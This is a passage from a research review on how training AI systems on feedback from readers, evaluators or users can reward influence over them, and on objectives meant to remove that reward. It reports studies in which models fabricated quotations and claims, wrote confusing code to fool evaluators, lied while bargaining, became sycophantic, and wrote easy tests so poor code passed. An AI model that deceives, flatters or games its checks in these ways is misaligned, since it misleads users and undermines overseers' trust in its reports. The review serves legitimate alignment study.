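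Meta has trained a model on how real readers responded to ads, whereas nobody in that test bought anything. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for advertisers' text. The researchers used past ads that differed only in their text to train a reward model on which wording got more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

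In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose tool used a model trained only to imitate good examples. The new wording therefore changed what some readers did. The main results cover clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not the accuracy of the ads. But AdLlama has a safeguard that El and Zou's models lacked, because an advertiser who knows the product must select each text before it runs.

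### Evaluators looking for the right answer

Unlike a buyer, who can choose whatever she likes, an evaluator has to work out whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on evaluators' approval makes answers better or only more convincing. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model.

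In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

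Wen and colleagues computed the training reward without asking the evaluators. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on earlier verdicts on similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators usually tried a few simple test cases.

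| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. After the first run, evaluators gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

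The trained reading model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied more on test cases. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less. Rewarding the appearance of correctness therefore seems to have caused much of the damage.

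Major bugs found later in the training set-up change how far the reading result applies. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported that the code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its usual length, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

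Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference run with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the text again, accuracy was lower but still did not fall during training, so the cuts may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problems.

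The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice and that busy evaluators cannot check a long passage either. That is true of some workplaces, but the paper had presented its set-up as standard training. Human evaluators still approved more wrong answers after this training. But we can infer little from this about how often ordinary training has the same effect, because the reading model could rarely have earned its reward by finding the right answer.

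### What each judge can check

El and Zou's simulated buyers saw the two pitches but not the product description. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description did not mention, and the buyers had no way to notice. A real buyer might discover a false claim when the parcel arrived, but a company that trains on sales would already have counted the sale. The company could catch some false claims by subtracting returned purchases from its sales count.

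The simulated voters did not see the candidate's biography, and no later event shows that a vote was wrong in the way that a returned parcel shows that a purchase was bad. A campaign statement can also win votes by making people angry at the other side without saying anything false.

Evaluators have more to check against than buyers or voters do, and are limited mainly by time. Training can therefore favour errors that take longer to find than the evaluator has, like those in the tangled programs.

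In bargaining, the other side can resist by refusing the price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle as buyers and sellers, each with a limit price that the other side might or might not know. Untrained models often misled each other about their limits but did not get better prices by doing so. Training Qwen3-8B on its own profit improved its deals and made it less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and reduced the total gains from trade.

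Dishonesty in a trained model does not by itself show that training caused it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that 12.6% of 2,583 emails between trading agents were misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although the experimenters had done nothing to provoke them.

The signals also differ in how much they reveal about the judge. El and Zou's models had no information about who would read a text, and the majority decided which text won. The models could therefore learn what most readers liked, but they could not single out gullible readers, which the chatbots with notes on each user did. Wen and colleagues' programming reward revealed more about the judge, because it was based on running a few easy tests, as the evaluators usually did.

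In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader with a reward after every turn of a conversation. They calculated the reward from the internal probabilities of the model that played the listener. Listeners fully accepted this persuader's request 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best alternative version the researchers trained. A company can't measure a customer's beliefs this way, but it could ask her after each message how convinced she is.

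### Steering people or copying a style

A reader may choose a pitch because she enjoys the writing or because it has changed what she believes about the product. El and Zou's results don't separate these two reasons. A version of the cut-path test could, by training a second model on the choices of buyers who have also read the original product description. Those buyers would still favor clear writing, but an invented material would no longer change what they believed.

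Their experiment also lacks a control for the effects of imitation. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own text, which might change its habits regardless of which texts the readers prefer. Training another model on randomly chosen texts would measure that change. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misaligned models have this kind of weakness, and that researchers overinterpret what models do because they run too few causal tests.

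Learned steering is easier to establish when the reward measures change in the listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. A larger model played the juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The main reward was the rise in this probability over three turns. If the juror's belief had stayed fixed, every argument would have earned the same reward, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. The persuasiveness the models gained in training is therefore learned steering, at least of a simulated juror.

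After training with a juror who started at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 86 points, up from 49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Arguments with fabrications tended to move the juror further, but so did some honest methods, such as logical appeals.

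Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The fabrications became more obvious as training went on, but the later models were worse at recognising them. Some of the false claims may therefore have been unrecognised mistakes that training rewarded.

Simulated listeners may reward different things from real ones. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared the two over several turns of persuasion and found that language models given ordinary instructions to play a listener did not reproduce how people's beliefs change.

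*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real people. In one experiment, British adults discussed political issues with Llama models instructed to persuade them. Some models had been trained to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Others used a reward model, trained on how far earlier participants had changed their minds, to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

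Copying made no significant difference to persuasion (0.26 points on a 100-point scale) and made the models' claims more accurate. Picking replies by their predicted effect increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Picking replies this way did not change the persuading model's weights, but a developer could train a model on the same predictions.

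So a model can learn the style of successful conversations without becoming more persuasive. Some of those conversations may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model can't copy that. El and Zou's method avoids part of this problem by comparing two texts shown to the same readers.

The false claims do not seem to have made the replies more persuasive. The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, and people tended to change their minds more when replies contained more such claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

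## Live chatbots trained on users' reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested them on the public. They went through the feedback loop only once, but with real people instead of simulated users.

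### Training for hearts

The Meta researchers chose hearts because people who gave them tended to come back. When a new user gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts and stayed longer.

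Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million past replies to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. The model's input is the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers over-represented replies that received one, making them 10% of the examples.

To check the reward model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate those versions had produced in live tests. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

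They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3 in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
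| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one user can send many prompts and the calculation treats them as independent.

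Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Helpfulness scores fell, which Han and colleagues attribute to a trade-off in which the more training pushes toward hearts, the less it can push toward anything else. These scores come from another reward model, so it is hard to say how much worse the answers became for users.

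### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it wished them well and signed off each time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

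One explanation is that the chatbot copied a surface cue. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The reward model would then score farewells highly even if they had never caused anyone to give a heart. The other explanation is that the chatbot learned to steer users, since a warm farewell might prompt them to wrap up the conversation, which is when people give hearts.

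The gibberish conversation looks like cue copying, since that user had shown no sign of being pleased or about to leave. Extra farewells can explain little of the 28% rise in the heart rate. Even if each one had doubled a reply's chance of a heart, about two more per hundred replies would have raised the rate by only about 2%.

The missing follow-up questions are better evidence of steering, because a user who gets no question has less reason to continue. Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt, so someone who gives one heart at the end of each chat has a higher rate if the chats are short. Shorter conversations could therefore have raised the rate without anyone giving more hearts, but the researchers don't report whether conversations became shorter.

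Meta could test the two explanations by adding a farewell to randomly chosen replies and counting the hearts. A reward model fitted to past conversations learns which features of replies accompany hearts, but those features may not cause them. The correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule out this problem, because none of the ten versions used to calculate it had been trained to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

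Still, the three-way comparison is good evidence that training on users' reactions changed the chatbot's tone and habits. Only a cut-path test could show whether the chatbot got hearts by changing its users.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

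The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used memory, and fresher training data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so their ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

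This account is plausible and resembles the trade-off in Meta's experiment, where putting more weight on hearts meant putting less on helpfulness. But OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and doesn't describe a version trained without the thumbs signal. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from training on ratings.

### Selection by A/B test

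Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's tests on stored examples had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was choosing between two models partly by how well users liked them. This choice could have favoured the sycophantic model even if training had never used thumbs-up data, because an A/B test compares models' behaviour regardless of what caused it. Population-based training rewarded influence in a similar way in the earlier experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

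This kind of selection is much weaker than training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas a training run can include thousands of updates to the weights. A few yes-or-no decisions are unlikely to build an elaborate new behaviour, but they can let through one that arose in some other way.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) explains how a model can win an A/B test by changing what users ask for. In its example, 100 users try each of two models, and everyone begins by asking for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, and users who get an unusable one leave. The new model's drafts are often excellent, so 80 of its users come back with a difficult writing task and 10 with another routine one. With the old model, 10 come back with a difficult task and 80 with a routine one.

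The new model is as good as the old one at routine tasks and succeeds at 70% of the difficult ones, compared with 30% for the old model. But its success rate in the second round is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the old model, because most of its users now bring difficult tasks. The old model would score higher in an A/B test that averaged the two rounds.

The 11.1-point gap in the second round has two parts. If both models received the old model's mix of tasks, the new one would do 4.4 points better. But it receives a harder mix, which lowers its performance by 15.6 points. Apart from their signs, these parts are the learning and steering terms that Hardt and colleagues found in performative prediction.

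Li points out that a model could exploit the second term by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging people from attempting hard ones. A benchmark with fixed prompts removes that term, but it can still miss problems it doesn't measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. Li recommends reporting success separately for each kind of task, which would reveal the new model's advantage in the email example.

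After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, it also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in feedback. That could help if people tire of flattery, but it could also reward the model for making users dependent on it.

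### Choosing instructions by who comes back

A developer can also use A/B tests to search for better instructions without changing a model's weights. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They repeated the following procedure eight times:

1. AI agents study recent conversations and write up to three new versions of the chatbot's instructions.
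2. Clinical experts review the new versions.
3. Randomly assigned users try them for about 48 hours.
4. The version that most increases next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, replaces the current one. If none increases it, the current one stays.

Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives an estimated 29.4% rise in retention over the eight rounds. This is too high, because the winner of a noisy comparison usually owes part of its measured gain to luck. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%.

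They also checked every version for sycophancy and safety violations, and rejected any that did worse on either. In the fourth round, instructions to be brief did acceptably on retention but made 13.8% of messages sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current instructions, so they rejected that version. The winning version in the fifth round told the chatbot to put honesty before agreement. Its measured gain in retention was 5.1%, or about 2.6% after correction.

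So selecting for return visits doesn't always favour flattery, and a developer who tests for sycophancy can reject sycophantic versions. This is evidence only about selection, because the model behind the chatbot did not learn from the results.

It is less clear why the winning instructions brought people back. The final set told Ash not to look for deeper feelings behind what users said, and to give practical advice when they asked for it. Users may have returned because they felt better understood, or because the chatbot had stopped raising painful subjects. Avoiding those subjects could be bad for some people in distress.

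Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a stand-in for benefit by citing research in which Ash users who engaged more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. That association doesn't show that raising retention improves people's health. The researchers acknowledge that the outcomes they care about most, such as changes in symptoms, take too long to measure for each revision of the instructions.

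### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, describes a longer loop that did change the weights. Its models play characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 generations of models, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and used conversations with deployed models to train later ones. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

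Users' reactions had a smaller role in training than this goal might suggest. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict five user reactions, but the data were noisy. It used only two of these models, which predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write back within ten minutes, and only to help select replies for the chatbot to imitate.

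Week-long A/B tests then measured how users responded. Seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8% increase in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% increase in how much active users engaged with them. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than changes to the text. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised regular use by 1.7% in one test, and pictures they sent unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% rise in the next version.

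The team also used live tests to choose its training methods. It switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after the new one raised regular use by 1.5% in a comparison. Selection on users' behaviour therefore affected how later models would learn, as well as which finished model Meta released.

The twelfth generation shows how this kind of training can go wrong. The reward model scored its replies above the previous generation's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test prompts. In the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less and regular use barely changed. Emoji use had also jumped. The team concluded that the model had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

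As with Meta AI's goodbyes, the reward model had overestimated how much people would like a habit. Live tests can catch such mistakes when the habit puts users off, but they are much less likely to catch a habit that harms users while keeping them engaged.

Across the 15 generations, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. The team tracked a dozen such characteristics, but agreement with mistaken users was not one of them. The results therefore show that Meta made the characters more engaging, but not whether it did so partly by making them sycophantic or by changing what users wanted.

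### Where sycophancy comes from

A common explanation of sycophancy is that annotators prefer replies that agree with them, so chatbots trained on their preferences learn to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

A model first learns to predict ordinary text, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two replies. If the common explanation were right, most of the sycophancy would appear during preference training.

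The researchers ran three tests at each stage. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and the third measures how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
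|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

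In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions increased most after preference training, rising 11.7 points when its developers rewarded answers that a computer could check.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. For every model, the four datasets that triggered it most were used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

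On average, the preferred replies in the preference data triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones. So the preferences tended to favour sycophancy, as the common explanation predicts, but they usually had little effect on models that were already sycophantic. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake on only some prompts.

Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. Some scores were also so high after fine-tuning that they had little room to rise.

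The study doesn't test repeated training on live users either. The preference stage used a fixed set of judgements, so nobody talked to the resulting model, changed in response and then rated its successor. The study helps explain why a chatbot is sycophantic before its users rate anything, but not why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic in April 2025, after OpenAI had released it.

### Whose preferences, and what the model knows about the user

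The source of the ratings also matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements and separated warranted agreement from agreement with claims that needed correction. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

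The difference was 10.6 points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset designed to capture values from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

The Chatbot Arena votes are the most relevant to live products because they came from people judging replies in their own conversations. When these users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. It was 3.4 points in favour among the crowdworkers and 2.3 points against agreement in the five-country dataset. Training on users' votes could therefore reward sycophancy more than training on annotators' judgements does. This is a prediction, because the researchers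 analysed the votes without training a model on them.

Sycophancy can also grow when no person gives feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge, using instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked 20 values because they were likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, the models trained to show them sometimes agreed inappropriately more often than the others and sometimes less often.

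The researchers found a larger effect without any training. When they gave 14 finished models a short profile that matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the messages to invite sycophancy, so these figures don't show how often sycophancy happens in real products.

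This could matter for the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's memory as well as its rewards. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Some of the behaviour users noticed may therefore have come from information about them in the model's memory rather than from training on their ratings.

The two causes could also reinforce each other if a company trains on ratings from conversations that include profiles, as Williams and colleagues did with notes about simulated users.

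## Training objectives that remove the reward for influence

The judge models that filtered Williams and colleagues' training data removed many harmful replies, but users' ratings still rewarded the ones that got through. Another approach is to change the reward so that influencing people no longer raises it. A reply earns reward through influence when it changes someone, the change alters the feedback, and training credits that feedback to the reply. A developer can rarely stop replies from changing people, but can stop those changes from altering the feedback or stop training from crediting the altered feedback to the reply.

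### Shortening the horizon

Myopic training doesn't reward slow effects, so a recommender gains no reward from hardening the views of the left-wing reader in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions, a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows, and makes some other influence suboptimal, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They add that a shorter horizon leaves out later harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes.

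Myopic training does not prevent steering within a single reply, where the reply changes the user's mood before she rates it. The therapy conversations in Williams and colleagues' study ended after one reply, so training was already myopic, but the chatbot still learned to approve of harmful plans.

A system can also look myopic without being so. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, but the session length it predicts includes everything the viewer watches afterwards.

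Suppose each session has two videos. Sessions that start with video A last 20 minutes. Video B holds the viewer for only 5 minutes, but it leaves her in a mood to watch video C for 30. At first the recommender follows B with an ordinary video that she watches for 10 minutes, so sessions that start with B last 15 minutes and the recommender usually starts with A. From the few sessions in which C happened to follow B, it learns to show C after B. Sessions that start with B now last 35 minutes, and after the next retraining the recommender starts with B.

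Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that real platforms are more complicated because users and content keep changing. Krueger and colleagues found that selection among models can also undo myopic training.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) supports both the remedy and the warning. It compares transformers trained with different rewards on tasks where they had to decide what information to gather. Those trained on the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner, while those trained with a one-step reward behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. But a model trained with rewards for individual steps still behaved like the planner when those rewards preserved the outcome objective.

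### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

Path-specific objectives keep the long horizon but remove the effect that changing a person has on the reward. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed them in 2022, first divide the world into "delicate" parts and the rest. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A user's preferences might be delicate, but her loyalty to a news site might not be, because a site may reasonably earn loyalty through good service.

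They then draw a causal influence diagram. For a recommender, the important paths are

recommendation → clicks

recommendation → preferences → clicks

The system has an incentive to control her preferences if it could get a different reward by setting them directly. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through her preferences, to the reward. The method therefore scores each recommendation in an edited diagram that has no arrow from the recommendation to her preferences:

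score(a) = E[ U(a, Z₀) ]

Here a is the action, U is the total reward, and Z₀ is the "natural" value of the delicate state, the one it would have had after some default action. This turns the cut-path test into a training objective.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z₀. The developer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state tends to develop by itself, or freeze the state at its current value. With any of these methods, the incentive returns if the estimate depends on the action being scored.

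Their first example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An agent trained the ordinary way pushes the person and takes the short path. If training instead treats the person's position as delicate and scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, pushing them gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it doesn't try to keep them where they were.

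We can do the same for a session of 30 articles with the left-wing reader, who becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles each time a right-wing one hardens her views. The table compares a feed of only left-wing articles with one that shows 11 right-wing articles first. In the last row, the default is a mixed feed in which every third article is right-wing.

| How her click rate is scored | 30 left-wing | 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing |
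|---|---|---|
| As it really develops | 12.0 clicks | 14.8 clicks |
| Frozen at 40% for left-wing articles | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| As it would develop with a mixed feed | 15.5 | 11.8 |

When the recommender is scored on real clicks, hardening the user's views is the better strategy. With either path-specific score, showing the 11 right-wing articles loses clicks and brings no benefit, so the recommender shows only left-wing articles.

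That removes the reward for changing her views, but it doesn't stop the recommender from changing them. Suppose left-wing articles harden her views as well, each raising her click rate on them by 1% of its current value. After 30 articles, the rate has risen from 40% to about 54%. The frozen score leaves out this rise, so the recommender still shows her 30 left-wing articles. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three ways of estimating Z₀ on the simulated news site. Each slowed the drift in users' interests by a similar amount without stopping it, and added less than 15% to training time.

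Unlike myopic training, the method can remove the reward for influence within a single step. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches her taste, but she also watches anything addictive, so always showing addictive content earns as much reward as matching her taste. If the designer instead scores the recommender on an imaginary user who can resist addictive content, the recommender earns full reward only by matching her taste.

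### The causal knowledge this requires

To calculate the 8.7 clicks in the table, we need to know how often the reader would click on left-wing articles after seeing 11 right-wing ones, if those had not hardened her views. We can't observe this, even with an A/B test. The test can show some people the right-wing articles and withhold them from others, but it can't give one person the first group's history and the second group's views.

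Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot generally identify these effects over more than one time step, so a developer needs a simulator or extra assumptions about how views affect clicks. The developer also has to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state is a user's beliefs, and decide what to include in the diagram. If the recommender can influence users' moods but the diagram includes only their political views, the recommender will still earn reward by influencing moods.

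Raters may prefer long replies from a language model whatever the replies contain. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore aims for a reward model whose scores would stay the same if only the length changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of replies that differ only in length, which are hard to write. The method instead uses an easier requirement, that scores be statistically independent of length. The paper notes that this independence is necessary for that goal but doesn't guarantee it. A reward model could meet the requirement and still favour long replies to some questions and short replies to others.

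A rater's relief is also hard to measure, unlike length. To use this method against steering, a developer would need to know how each reply changed the person who rated it.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, apply a similar idea to a finished model. They adjust its internal activity so that it gives the answer it would have given without pressure from the user, but can still change that answer in response to evidence. In their test, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or pressure depending only on how reliable the source is. This method could make a chatbot less sycophantic without retraining, but it doesn't change the reward, so later training on users' ratings could still favour agreement.

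### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

A forecaster's incentive to steer is easier to remove, because the developer can sometimes hide the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose doing this at random. Most of the time, people read the answer and the system receives no reward. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure event, nobody reads it, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

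R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, o is the forecast, F is the outcome, and S is a proper scoring rule. A forecast that nobody reads can't affect the outcome, so the best forecast is the average outcome in a world without it.

In the petrol example, when the newspaper hides its forecast, the stations run dry in 30% of weeks regardless of what the forecast was. The best-scoring hidden forecast is therefore 0.30, whereas the search produced a forecast of 1 when it scored published forecasts.

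The drawback is that the forecast is wrong when people read it. Publishing 0.30 raises the true rate to 45%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read. But if a company would otherwise make 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8.

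How much this matters depends on what people want to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the answer to help us prevent them. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for that purpose, even though people who read it may keep it from coming true.

Hiding forecasts also wastes most of the data, because the system learns only from the hidden ones. To estimate the 30% shortage rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the newspaper needs about 84 hidden weeks. If it hides one forecast in ten, collecting them takes about 16 years. A website that makes a million forecasts a day could collect 10,000 examples in that day by hiding 1% of them.

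*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every answer the system actually gives. The system then needs a good model of what would happen if nobody read them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also limit the questions to those whose answers the automatic process can score without anyone reading them. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, the researchers must be willing to test the treatment even when they can't see the answer. The researchers also mustn't ask a second system the same question after an erasure, since the first system would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second system's answer.

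The method doesn't carry over to chatbots trained on ratings, because nobody can rate a reply without reading it.

### Replacing outcomes with an overseer's judgement

A myopic system may be too short-sighted to do useful work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore foresight without rewarding the system for what happens later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action with

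r(MONA) = r(now) + r(approval)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the action's results, of how much the action will help later. The system can therefore learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

The Google DeepMind team tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

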